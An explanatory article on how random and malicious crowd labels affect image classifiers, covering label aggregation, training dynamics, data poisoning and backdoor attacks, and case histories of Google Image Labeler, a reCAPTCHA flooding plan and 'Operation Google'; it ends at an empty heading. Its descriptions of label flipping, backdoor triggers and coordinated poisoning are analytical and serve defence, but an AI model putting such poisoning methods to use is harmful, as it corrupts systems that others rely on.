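# How random and malicious crowd labels change the behaviour of image classifiers

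## How crowd labels train an image classifier, and how they get corrupted

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Developers train it by collecting example pictures, attaching a class name (a label) to each, and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. Those labels often come from crowds: paid workers on online marketplaces, volunteers, or anonymous web users. Some of these people make mistakes, some click at random to get paid, and a few give false answers on purpose. Researchers call wrong labels "label noise", whatever their cause, and call the share of labels that are wrong the "noise rate". *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimated noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets.

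False labels can enter a dataset without changing what the trained classifier does. Several steps lie between a worker's click and the classifier's prediction, and a false answer can lose its effect at any of them.

### From a click to a class name

ImageNet is a dataset of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), its creators took class names from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and entered them into several search engines. The pictures returned for "Burmese cat", for example, became candidates for that class, so people only had to check a proposed label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, saw a description of the class and a grid of candidates, and selected every picture that contained the object.

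A yes-or-no check limits what a bad worker can do, because the worker can't relabel a cat as a truck. A careless yes keeps a picture that the search engine retrieved by mistake, and a careless no discards a good one. Other projects ask workers to choose among all the classes, which lets them assign any wrong class.

A label rarely depends on one person's answer because, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains, people make mistakes and some don't follow the instructions. ImageNet's creators had several people judge each picture independently, with more people for harder classes. Identifying Burmese cats might take five people, while identifying cats in general might take far fewer. At least ten people voted on an initial set of pictures in each class, and voting on the remaining pictures continued until each reached a confidence threshold. *Patterns, predictions,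 and actions* (2021) reports that about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, while *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports about 25,000.

Some projects also test workers with gold questions, whose answers the organisers already know. The Places team, which built a dataset of scenes such as cliffs and bedrooms, gave each worker a batch of 750 pictures with 60 control pictures mixed in. Half of the controls were true examples of the class. *Places* (2016) reports that the team kept a batch only if the worker got at least 90% of the controls right. A worker who clicked at random, or who always accepted the default answer, "No", would get about half of them right.

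Aggregation then combines several people's answers into one label. The simplest method, a majority vote, treats all annotators as equally reliable. They are not, so many projects use a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability along with the labels. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this approach to Dawid and Skene, who in the late 1970s gave each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true class. An ideal annotator's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The model can discount someone who clicks at random because their answers are unrelated to other people's. It assumes that, for a given true class, annotators make errors independently of one another.

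Training usually uses the aggregated labels, although some newer methods use every individual answer and estimate reliability during training. The trained classifier is then used to classify unlabelled pictures.

### What one wrong label does in training

A picture enters the classifier as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Layers of arithmetic, controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called weights, turn the grid into one score per class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

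$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Scores of 2.0 for cat, 0.75 for dog and 0.05 for truck give probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the labelled class. If the classifier sees a picture of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the loss is $-\ln 0.70$, or 0.36, when the label is "cat", and $-\ln 0.20$, or 1.61, when someone has labelled it "dog". The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, shows that the resulting push on each class's score equals the label (one for the labelled class, zero for the rest) minus the current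 probability.

In the example, the push from the true label is +0.3 on cat, −0.2 on dog and −0.1 on truck. With the false label, it is −0.7 on cat, +0.8 on dog and −0.1 on truck. The false label raises the wrong class and lowers the right one, and its push is stronger because the classifier was already mostly right. If one update moved the scores by half these amounts, the probability of cat would fall from 70% to about 56%, and the probability of dog would rise from 20% to about 34%.

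A false label on one picture also affects predictions for other pictures, because the classifier uses the same weights for all of them. The thesis demonstrates this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large update on a "4", the classifier also gave more probability to "4" when it saw a "9", which looks similar, while its prediction for a "0" hardly changed. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) had already described this tendency for an update on one image to change predictions much more for similar images than for dissimilar ones. On two synthetic datasets, the correlation between the distance separating two points and the size of the change that an update on one caused at the other was −0.97 and −0.92 for ordinary neural networks, against −0.48 and −0.14 for purely linear ones. These experiments did not set out to study false labels,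 but the update rule works the same way whether a label is true or false. A cat labelled "dog" should therefore raise the probability of "dog" for similar cats and have little effect on predictions for trucks.

If most of the similar pictures carry the right label, their updates counteract the wrong label by pulling the prediction for the mislabelled cat towards "cat". In the thesis's experiment with a small network and artificial three-class data, the prediction for a mislabelled example first moved towards the true class because its neighbours' updates dominated. Once the network had fitted the neighbours, their updates shrank to almost nothing, and the example's own label pulled the prediction towards the wrong class. On a plot, the prediction follows a zigzag, and the last stretch is memorisation, which means fitting an individual training example without learning a pattern that carries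 over to new images.

The early protection depends on similar pictures having true labels. Hundreds of correctly labelled pictures strongly counteract a single false label on a similar picture, but if many similar pictures carry the same false label, the effects of those labels on the classifier add up.

### Who gives false labels

It therefore matters whether false labels are scattered or agree with one another, which depends largely on who gave them. We distinguish five sources of false labels by what the labeller wants and whether anyone else is involved.

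Honest workers can mislabel a picture because, for example, it is blurred or they cannot tell one breed of cat from another. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) models an honest worker as someone who answers correctly with high probability when their skill exceeds the task's difficulty, and guesses otherwise. An honest worker can therefore look like someone who is not trying when the task is hard. Real mistakes are often less random than this model allows, because people confuse things that look alike.

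A random clicker, called a "spammer" in the literature, gives answers that carry no information about the image. *Double or Nothing* (2014), a study of payment schemes, explains that when pay depends on the number of tasks completed, answering at random is an easy way to earn money. Random clickers do not coordinate with each other or care what the classifier later does.

A lone prankster knows the right answer but deliberately gives a wrong one. Other people's votes usually outweigh the prankster's, but many projects can afford only one label per picture. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) describes a "data flooding" attack in that setting, in which one person supplies an overwhelming number of false labels compared with everyone else. Gold questions may not catch a careful prankster. The 2013 model includes an evasive type who answers easy tasks correctly and lies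 only on harder ones, although the experiments used only a simpler type.

Colluding annotators agree on false answers, so their errors reinforce one another. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated this by drawing a class at random and having every colluding worker answer with it. Majority voting and models in the style of Dawid and Skene both treat agreement as evidence that a label is correct, and collusion violates the latter's assumption that workers make errors independently. No colluder needs to submit many labels, and Dawson and Polikar observe the same about their "multiple adversaries" attack, in which many people each add a modest number of false labels.

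A targeted attacker, who may act alone or recruit others, picks images and labels for their effect on the trained classifier. The attack differs from a prank in its goal, which may not be visible in any single label. For example, a "dog" label on a picture of a cat is the same training example whether it came from a tired worker, a prankster or an attacker.

### The patterns that false labels form

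Researchers can't observe labelers' motives directly, so they describe noise by its pattern. The basic tool is the transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true class receives each label. Each row stands for a true class and sums to one. The two invented examples below both have a 20% noise rate.

| True class | Symmetric: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | Asymmetric: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" |
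|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over all the wrong classes. With $c$ classes and noise rate $\tau$, the transition matrix has $1-\tau$ on its diagonal and $\tau/(c-1)$ everywhere else. Asymmetric noise makes some wrong classes more likely than others, as when people label cats as dogs far more often than as trucks. Its extreme form is pair noise, where all the errors in a class go to one other class.

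*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) uses symmetric noise to model labellers who maliciously assign random labels, and asymmetric noise to model labellers who confuse ambiguous classes, such as a truck and an automobile in a low-resolution picture. "Maliciously" is doubtful, since most people who label at random seem to want money rather than to cause damage. Malicious labellers could also produce strongly asymmetric noise, for example by agreeing to label every cat a dog.

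Random clicking also needs a small correction before it fits the table. Suppose that 20% of the answers to a ten-class task are random clicks, that each picture gets one answer, and that everyone else is right. One random click in ten hits the true class by chance, so the clicks make 18% of all labels wrong, not 20%. In general a share $\alpha$ of random answers produces a noise rate of

$$\alpha \times \frac{c-1}{c}$$

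*Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) lists two conventions for random label noise, which differ in whether a random flip can land on the true label. A noise rate of "20%" can therefore mean different amounts of error in different experiments. The difference is largest in yes-or-no tasks, where half of the random clicks are right, so 20% random clicking gives 10% wrong labels.

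A single table still gives every picture of a cat the same chance of a wrong label. With instance-dependent noise, that chance depends on the individual image, so a blurred picture of a cat is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Song and colleagues noted in 2020 that most methods for handling label noise dealt only with the simpler kind, because the dependence on the image is hard to model.

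Labeller-dependent noise also varies with who labels the image. In Dawson and Polikar's version, each labeller makes different kinds of errors on a different share of the images, and some labellers act in bad faith. A bad-faith labeller gives the class that seems second most likely to them, which is the false answer easiest to mistake for an honest one. If they misjudge the image, they can accidentally give the correct label.

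### Data poisoning and its aims

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change the trained model, so random clicking does not qualify, however much harm it does. Surveys divide poisoning by what the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew on the division in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) for its own taxonomy, NIST (2025).

An attacker may try to raise the classifier's error rate on ordinary images in general. The simplest method is label flipping, which means supplying examples with false labels. NIST says this may take a large percentage of false examples, and that ordinary performance measures usually reveal the drop in accuracy.

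An attacker may also want the model to misclassify one chosen image, or a small set of images, without changing its other results. Someone who controls labels can insert several examples with the wrong label, and the model will learn that label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls such attacks particularly insidious because most users see a system that functions normally.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when the image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. NIST names BadNets (2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In BadNets, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class.

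An attacker's options depend on what the project lets them change. Someone who contributes images can add a patch to them, and may not need false labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, though this typically takes more poisoned examples. Someone who only labels images cannot add a patch, but could in principle plant a backdoor using a feature the images already contain. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes natural attributes such as glasses among possible triggers, so a labeller could give every face with glasses the same false name.

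NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases it describes involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-detection service, but no image classifier.

### The behaviours that can change

Corrupted labels can alter a classifier in several ways, and each calls for its own measurement.

| Behaviour | How to measure it |
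|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | The share of ordinary, correctly labelled test images that the model classifies correctly |
| Confusions between particular classes | For each true class, the share of test images that the model puts into each wrong class |
| Differences between training runs | Train again on the same data with new random starting weights and a new order of images, then count the predictions that change |
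| Misplaced confidence | The gap between the probability the model gives its answers and how often they are right (calibration error) |
| Sensitivity to small image changes | Alter test images slightly, for instance with faint noise, and count the predictions that change |
| Offensive outputs | Count the predictions whose class name insults the person or thing in the picture |
| Attack success rate | The share of the attacker's chosen test images that the model classifies as the attacker wants |

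Developers check clean accuracy most readily, but it can miss nearly everything else in the table. An error on one chosen picture changes accuracy on 10,000 test images by only 0.01 percentage points. Labelling a person with an insult lowers accuracy no more than mistaking a truck for a car. A backdoor may not change clean accuracy at all, because ordinary test images lack the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting both a backdoor's attack success rate and the change in clean accuracy, because a smaller change makes the attack less likely to be noticed.

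## Organised false labelling in Google Image Labeler and reCAPTCHA

Google Image Labeler and reCAPTCHA both gathered labels from unpaid, anonymous web users, and groups of users tried to fill both sets of records with nonsense answers they had agreed on. Google Image Labeler was an online game, open from 2006 to 2011, in which two strangers scored points by typing the same word for a picture. In 2009, reCAPTCHA was a security check in which people proved they were human by reading words that software could not. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led reCAPTCHA and had invented the game that Google adapted. He relied in both projects on the idea that an answer is probably right if people who can't talk to each other agree on it.

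### A label from two strangers

Von Ahn called his original the ESP Game because players had to guess what an unseen partner was typing. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the rules. Two players see the same picture and type guesses until both have typed the same word. In the paper's example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the other types "handbag" and then "purse", and "purse" becomes a label for the picture. The pair then moves on, trying to match on as many pictures as possible in two and a half minutes. The picture is all the players have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match, even though nobody asks them to.

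Once a pair agrees on a word, later pairs who see the same picture can't use it and have to find new words. Between August and December 2003, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed a sample of 20 pictures with six labels each to 15 people, who judged that only 1.7% of the words had nothing to do with the picture. The sample is small, but it gives a rough error rate for ordinary play.

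Google launched its version of the ESP Game at the end of August 2006. Messina (2006) quotes von Ahn confirming that Google had licensed the game. Shostack + Friends' *Google whitewash* (2006) reproduces the launch rules, which gave each pair of players 90 seconds and let them look through the pictures afterwards. According to Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* (2006), von Ahn had told an audience at Google that summer that 5,000 simultaneous players could label every image in the company's index in two months. Google wanted the labels for image search. Von Ahn and Dabbish had also suggested using such labels to train computer vision programs, so a false label could in principle end up in a classifier's training data.

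### Why repeated agreement should filter out errors

Von Ahn and Dabbish expected some players to cheat. Two friends paired together could agree on any word, so the server started games only every 30 seconds and paired the waiting players at random. It also refused to pair two players with the same internet address. The designers could also require several pairs to agree on a word before attaching it to a picture, but in 2004 the game accepted a word after one pair agreed on it.

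In a talk at Google in July 2006, von Ahn said the game used test images as gold questions and stored a player's guesses only if the player labelled these images successfully.

Suppose that $X$ is the chance that a label is false even though the players passed the tests. If the game stores a word only after $N$ separate agreements, von Ahn's argument puts the chance of storing a false one at

$$X^N$$

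With $X$ at 10% and three agreements, the formula gives 0.1%. For careless typing, it if anything overestimates the chance of a wrong label, because three mistaken pairs would also have to type the same wrong word.

But multiplying the chances is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that one pair's error makes the same error by another pair no more likely. That fails if some pictures attract a particular false word. Let $X$ now vary from picture to picture, and let $E$ stand for the average over all pictures. Then

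$$E[X^N] \ge (E[X])^N$$

The left side is the share of pictures that end up with a false label. The right side is the estimate from putting the average error rate into von Ahn's formula. This estimate is too low whenever $X$ varies and $N$ is more than one. In each row of this invented example, an average of one pair in ten agrees on the false word.

| Where pairs agree on the false word | After 1 agreement | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
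|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every picture, 10% of the time | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| On one picture in five, 50% of the time | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| On one picture in ten, every time | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, asking more pairs doesn't help. Measuring the error rate of single pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because that rate is 10% in every row.

Players can also cause the same failure deliberately. Von Ahn and Dabbish imagined a large group agreeing, perhaps through a post on a popular website, to type "a" for every picture. They thought it unlikely that random pairing would put two such players together. That is true while the group is small, because both partners must belong to it. If 1% of players belong to the group, one random pair in 10,000 can match on the agreed word. At 10% it is one pair in 100, and at 50% it is one in four.

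Von Ahn and Dabbish had countermeasures in mind in case a scheme spread. The server could detect it from a sharp fall in the average time to a match, because partners who type an agreed word match very quickly. It could then pair people with recordings of earlier players, who knew nothing of the scheme. It could also ban a word for the rest of a session once a pair had used it. Players could get round the ban with a list, typing "one" for the first picture and "two" for the second. Von Ahn and Dabbish relied on requiring several pairs to agree to guard against this.

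### Agreement without looking at the picture

Even players who wanted to play properly may not have chosen their labels independently. Players of Google's game soon learned that vague words scored faster. In the forum post *Google Image Labeler*, riospace (2006) described partners typing "women" for a picture of the actress Angelina Jolie because her name took longer to type and was harder to spell. A commenter on the technology site Slashdot had matched on "internet music" for a picture of a room because those words appeared on a screen in it.

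The same habit that produces these poor labels can also produce false ones. Players discussed the game in the comments under *Google Image Labeler Game*, a short blog post by Matt Cutts, an engineer at Google. One pointed out that if a photograph of a dog had the word "cat" printed underneath, and "dog" was off limits, both partners would enter "cat". Another admitted to matching on "pen" for an electronic gadget that was not a pen. A second pair would see the same caption or misleading shape and could easily make the same mistake.

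Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, measured how little the picture mattered. The authors, two of them at Microsoft Research, wrote a program that played Google's game without any access to the pictures. It used only the off-limits words, which are the labels that earlier pairs had agreed on. For a set $T$ of off-limits words, it ranked each possible next word $t$ by

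$$P(t \mid T) \propto P(t)\prod_{s \in T} P(s \mid t)$$

Here $P(t)$ is how common the word $t$ is as a label, and $P(s \mid t)$ is how often the word $s$ was already on a picture's list when players added $t$. The program estimated both from the label lists of other pictures. It also blended $P(s \mid t)$ with the overall frequency of $s$, so that two words that had never appeared together did not get a probability of zero. When the off-limits words were "car" and "suv", the program entered "wheels" and "vehicle" and then matched its human partner on "truck".

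Over 205 games, the program agreed with its partners on 69% of 1,335 images. It agreed on 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one off-limits word. These figures imply that it matched on roughly one in ten of the other 230 images, where it could only guess common words. It had about four guesses per image, and only 17% of the words it typed led to a match. The match was typically the second or third word the human had typed, so the program did not depend on partners tiring and resorting to obscure words.

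Robertson and colleagues complained that people were supplying words that a program could predict, though they stress that none of the labels were wrong. For example, 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". The result also matters for the reliability of labels, because a word could pass the agreement test when only one partner had seen the picture, and each new label depended partly on the old ones. If an early pair had wrongly agreed on "cat", anyone guessing from the existing labels would have been more likely to add "kitten".

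### "Carcinoma", "congenita" and the other planted words

On 28 September 2006, about four weeks after the launch, a player commented on Cutts's post that partners were typing "carcinoma", "accretion" and "bequeathing" for unrelated pictures. Other players then reported the same words and added "diphosphonate", "congenita", "forbearance" and "googley". The use of such words is the best-supported part of the story, because several people described it independently while it was happening. Later accounts add "abrasives" and "entrepreneurialism". All nine words begin with letters from A to G, which would be unlikely if people had picked them separately, so someone probably drew up a list.

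The words could spread because the game showed players what their partners had typed, though accounts differ on when. Some players later recalled that until about November 2006 they could see a partner's guesses during the game by moving the mouse over the picture. A comment from the first weeks mentions seeing them the same way, but on the results page after the game had ended. In either case, players paired with someone using the list could learn some of its words.

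One player described being shown a picture of a stamp and failing to match their partner on any obvious word. The player then pasted in seven of the odd words, and "bequeathing" matched. The partner had typed "bequeathing", "yellow" and "stamp". The player reported feeling bad about using the odd words, but it was the quickest way to score. Someone else proposed adding "miscellany" to as many pictures as possible to see whether it would catch on.

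Nobody in the discussion knew who had started it. Some blamed advertisers, since words such as "carcinoma" fetched high prices in Google's advertising system. Others thought Google was inserting the words itself, either through a computer-controlled partner or as a replacement for misspelled guesses. Jim Schrempp, a player who wrote up his own analysis, concluded that it was a rendezvous strategy, in which two strangers who both know an arbitrary word can match on it without using the picture.

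Schrempp's explanation fits the details best. An advertiser working alone would gain nothing, because a label needs two people. Players trying to rendezvous would need more than one word, since a word can't be used again for a picture once a pair has matched on it. They would also have reason to type the odd word first and switch to real descriptions if it failed, as the stamp player's partner did and as another commenter regularly saw.

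Players found one or two of these words already entered as soon as some pictures appeared. People may have pasted the words or used a script, or the guesses may have come from recordings. When an odd number of people were online, the game paired the extra player with stored guesses from an earlier game, so a recording of someone who used the list would replay those words to new players. If so, the intended defence against mass agreement would have helped the words to spread. Testing this explanation would require Google's server records.

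Nassim Jafarinaimi, a design researcher, later studied what players and critics had written about the game. Her summary, on the University of Washington's *Collaborative Games* page, lists five themes in their responses, including playing to subvert and break the game and the view that the game exploited its players. Her study supports the view that some players meant to cause damage, but it relied on what people chose to write online, so it can't be used to estimate how many did so or how many false labels they produced.

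### What Google changed, and what got through

Google had reportedly filtered out the words on the list by 7 February 2007. Some pictures on which players had come to expect those words now appeared with a notice that the partner wanted to pass, and in March those pictures disappeared for a while. These dates are less certain than the abuse itself because they come from later accounts based on what players noticed. A change to the scoring is better established, as Robertson and colleagues confirm that Google replaced the flat score with one between 50 and 150 points, depending on how specific a word was. They saw this as a response to the vague labels, not the planted ones.

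There is some evidence that false labels entered Google's records before the filter. One player commenting under Cutts's post reported seeing "diphosphonate" among the off-limits words for a picture it did not fit. Off-limits words were labels that earlier pairs had agreed on, so at least one pair had matched on "diphosphonate", and the label had met whatever threshold Google used. This single report does not show how common such cases were or whether Google later deleted the label.

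No published measurement accompanied the incident to show whether the false labels changed a trained classifier. Outsiders would have struggled to make one, since even for the original ESP Game, only about 60,000 labelled images were accessible in 2008, according to the ImageNet paper.

If someone had trained a classifier on the labels, some classes would probably have been affected more than others. Players typed the planted words for whatever picture came up, so flowers with ordinary labels would probably have far outnumbered those labelled "carcinoma", and predictions for flowers would have changed little. The effect on the class "carcinoma" would have been greater because few web pictures show tumours, so flowers and stamps could have made up much of its training data. An image search that used the labels could also have returned flowers to someone looking for carcinomas.

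The choice of words also made the prank easy to undo. One player observed that hardly anyone would type "accretion" by accident, so Google could delete every instance and lose almost no useful labels. The prank would have been far harder to detect if the group had chosen a common word such as "green".

### The reCAPTCHA flood

In 2009 a group with a more definite plan targeted von Ahn's other project, reCAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to keep out automated programs, usually by asking the visitor to read distorted text. reCAPTCHA used this effort to digitise books. It showed each visitor a control word, whose correct reading the system already had, and an unknown word from a scanned page, which two text-recognition programs had read differently. A visitor who got the control word right passed the test, and their reading of the unknown word counted as a vote. Once enough visitors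 had given the same reading, the unknown word became a control word for later visitors.

The control word is a gold question, and the reading of the unknown word is a label for a small picture. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), a blog post based partly on conversations with the people involved, describes how members of Anonymous, a loose collective associated with the message board 4chan, tried to exploit this arrangement. They were rigging *Time* magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people. They wanted the board's founder, known as moot, in first place, and the first letters of the top 21 names to spell a joke. Their programs cast thousands of votes a minute until *Time* added reCAPTCHA, which immediately stopped the programs.

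After failing to write software that could read the words, the group considered flooding the system with a false answer. Each member would type the control word correctly and enter "penis" for the unknown word. If they did this often enough, the system would accept "penis" as the reading of many unknown words and start using those words as controls. A voting program could then pass some of the tests by typing "penis" every time. The group also liked the idea of the word being scattered through digitised books.

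If the campaign had worked, the corruption would have reinforced itself. Participants would have passed the test when shown a falsely labelled control word, while anyone who read that word correctly would have failed, and the system would have discarded their honest reading of the other word.

The plan depended on telling the two words apart, and the group became good at it. They wrote rules for spotting the "real" word by its appearance and type, and found that they could often type that word alone and still pass. A gold question tests whether people are answering properly only if they can't recognise it as a gold question. Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, replied in the comments that skipping a word was only "marginally effective", because people did a so-so job of picking the right one.

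Von Ahn told Music Machinery that about 200,000 false answers would not come close to poisoning the reCAPTCHA database, and that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many. He said reCAPTCHA served over 400 million CAPTCHAs a week and showed each unknown word to several random users. He added that there were many other measures against such an attack, but did not list them.

His numbers hold up if we take the weekly total on trust. Even if the group had typed all 200,000 in a single week, they would have supplied 0.05% of the answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the system accepted a reading once three users in a row had given it. With three answers to a word, 400 million answers cover about 133 million words, and the expected number on which all three answers came from the flood is

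$$133{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005^3 \approx 0.02$$

So the group would most likely not have corrupted a single word. With 100 times as many answers, they would have supplied 5% of the total, and the same calculation gives about 17,000 false words. That is a millionfold increase, because the number of false words grows with the cube of the group's share. But the group could not have sustained that volume. At their peak of about 200 votes a minute, 20 million CAPTCHAs would have taken around ten weeks without a break.

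The calculation assumes that the system handed out words at random and that the group was a tiny share of its users. Both assumptions seem reasonable for reCAPTCHA. The second was weaker for Google Image Labeler, because new players kept learning the list from the results screen.

The figure of 200,000 is roughly the number of CAPTCHAs that the group typed by hand in order to vote. reCAPTCHA's support desk gave the same number, and "hundreds of hours" of effort, in its reply to Scott C (2009) in the forum thread *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*. Nobody counted how many of the 200,000 answers contained the obscenity. The number of false answers was probably much lower, because the group ran short of time, gave up the flood and turned to typing and voting as fast as they could. So the failure of the flood is less informative than it looks, because the system may never have faced a serious attempt.

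All the technical claims about reCAPTCHA's defences also come from the people who built it, who had an interest in reassuring customers. Von Ahn asked Music Machinery to reword the post so that no one would think the group had hacked reCAPTCHA. Maurer wrote that filters detected people who always typed offensive answers. When a reader objected that entering "cabbage" many times would work just as well, he replied that this was only one of the filters and that false results were "essentially impossible" even without it. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the argument from scale, but outsiders cannot check the filters, and neither Maurer nor von Ahn gave a count of false readings in the database.

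The group did win the poll, by hand. Their message was intact when *Time* published the results.

### Operation Google

Seven years later, 4chan users tried to corrupt a machine-learning system for text. Google had announced software to detect abusive comments. On 22 September 2016 someone on /pol/, the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, called for "Operation Google", in which people would replace racial and antisemitic slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "Google" and "Skype". The users hoped the software would learn to treat the names as abuse and Google would end up censoring its own name.

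This method differs from planting labels in Image Labeler because the participants controlled the examples rather than the labels. A comment that uses "Google" as a slur is abusive, so a moderator who marks it as abusive has labelled it correctly. This is similar to a clean-label attack on an image classifier.

Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) were already collecting the board's posts, so they could measure the campaign in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum*. Nobody outside Google could do the same for Image Labeler. On the day of the call, "Google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost double. The burst was over by 26 September, although both words stayed somewhat more common than before. The slurs they were meant to replace did not become less common.

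Hine and colleagues found very little sign of the campaign on Twitter. They searched more than 60 million tweets for five hashtags that the call had recommended. The most successful hashtag peaked on 23 September, when it appeared in five of 3,343,941 tweets. Counting hashtags misses anyone who used the code words without one, so the campaign's true reach on Twitter was probably larger, but it would have to be thousands of times larger to reach even 1% of that day's tweets. Press coverage was much more extensive, and Hine and colleagues judged the operation a success as propaganda. They did not test Google's moderation software, so their study does not show whether any classifier learned the code words.

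## Audits of crowd workers and published image datasets

The public learned of the Image Labeler and reCAPTCHA campaigns because participants talked about them, so these incidents can't show how common false answers are in ordinary crowd work. To find out, researchers have classified workers by the answers they give and searched finished datasets for wrong labels.

### How many workers answer badly

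Estimates of how common bad workers are vary with the task and the definition of a bad worker. One of the highest comes from *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, a 2011 study by Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff that used text, not images. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate the relevance of web documents to search queries on a five-point scale. They received 850 judgments from 33 workers and classified the workers by hand, comparing every vote with the majority's and looking for patterns such as repeated use of the same answer.

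By this test, 55% of the workers did the job properly, 6% meant well but were sloppy, and 39% were spammers. The spammers included random clickers, who made up 21% of all workers and answered correctly about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance with five options. Another 9% of workers mostly repeated the same one or two answers, and 9% seemed to answer some questions properly and the rest at random.

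The 39% figure represents only 13 of 33 workers. Even if those 33 were a random sample and every one was classified correctly, the true share could plausibly be from 25% to 56%. Comparing workers with the majority also becomes less reliable as spam increases, because the spammers' votes help decide the majority. Workers who keep repeating a favourite answer are especially troublesome, since two of them can agree on many questions without any contact and so look like colluding annotators.

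Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, replaced sorting by hand with a formula. In a yes-or-no task, let $\alpha$ be the chance that a worker says yes when the true answer is yes, and $\beta$ the chance that they say no when it is no. Raykar and Yu define a spammer as someone whose answers are independent of the truth, which means that $\alpha = 1 - \beta$. They score each worker by

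$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2$$

A perfect worker scores 1. A worker who flips a coin or says yes to everything scores 0. A worker who reverses every answer has $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and also scores 1, because a statistical model that detects the reversal can flip the answers back. Raykar and Yu call this worker malicious and don't count them as a spammer.

Only one of the six real datasets contained images. For it, 39 workers each looked at 108 pictures and decided whether the bird was an Indigo Bunting or a Blue Grosbeak. Without using the correct answers, the algorithm removed 11 workers (28%) as spammers, compared with between 3% and 12% on the five text datasets. The rate may have been higher for the birds because the task was harder. A worker who looked carefully but couldn't tell the species apart would score the same as one who never looked.

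Bad answers clearly damaged the majority vote, which was right for only 76% of the bird pictures. A Dawid-Skene-style model got 90% right with all 39 workers, and removing the spammers raised this only to 91%.

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) studied the largest sample in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, again with a task that did not involve images. They paid 1,000 workers on CrowdFlower 20 cents each to complete a survey about themselves and their recent tasks, and 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks. The researchers had left some of the platform's quality controls off to see how workers normally behave, so a smaller share might fail in a project with all the controls on.

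Experts then read the answers and found that only 335 of the 568 workers who passed both checks had given perfect responses. More than 20% of the other 233 gave answers that fit the format of the question but were irrelevant, such as "one, two, three" when asked for keywords. Some workers who failed a check had answered the rest of the survey well. Attention checks therefore miss some cheats and catch some people who are merely inattentive.

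Gadiraju and colleagues call much of this behaviour malicious, by which they mean that the worker has an ulterior motive, such as wanting to be paid for as little work as possible. They acknowledge that nobody can learn a worker's real intentions from the answers alone. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) adds that any definition of "spammer" includes some annotators and excludes others. The percentages above therefore measure different things, and averaging them would be a mistake.

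None of these studies measured how many workers set out to damage a dataset. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015) came closer by hiring workers through one task to attack another. Roughly a third were willing. That is worrying for any project whose adversaries can pay workers, but it doesn't show how many workers would attack a project unprompted.

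AI tools have since made the older figures harder to apply. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers in a small Mechanical Turk study had used a language model to summarise texts. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Neither study involved labelling images, so neither shows how common AI answers are in image datasets. An AI tool might well label pictures more accurately than a random clicker, but workers who rely on the same tool would make the same mistakes, much as colluding annotators do.

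### Searching finished datasets for wrong labels

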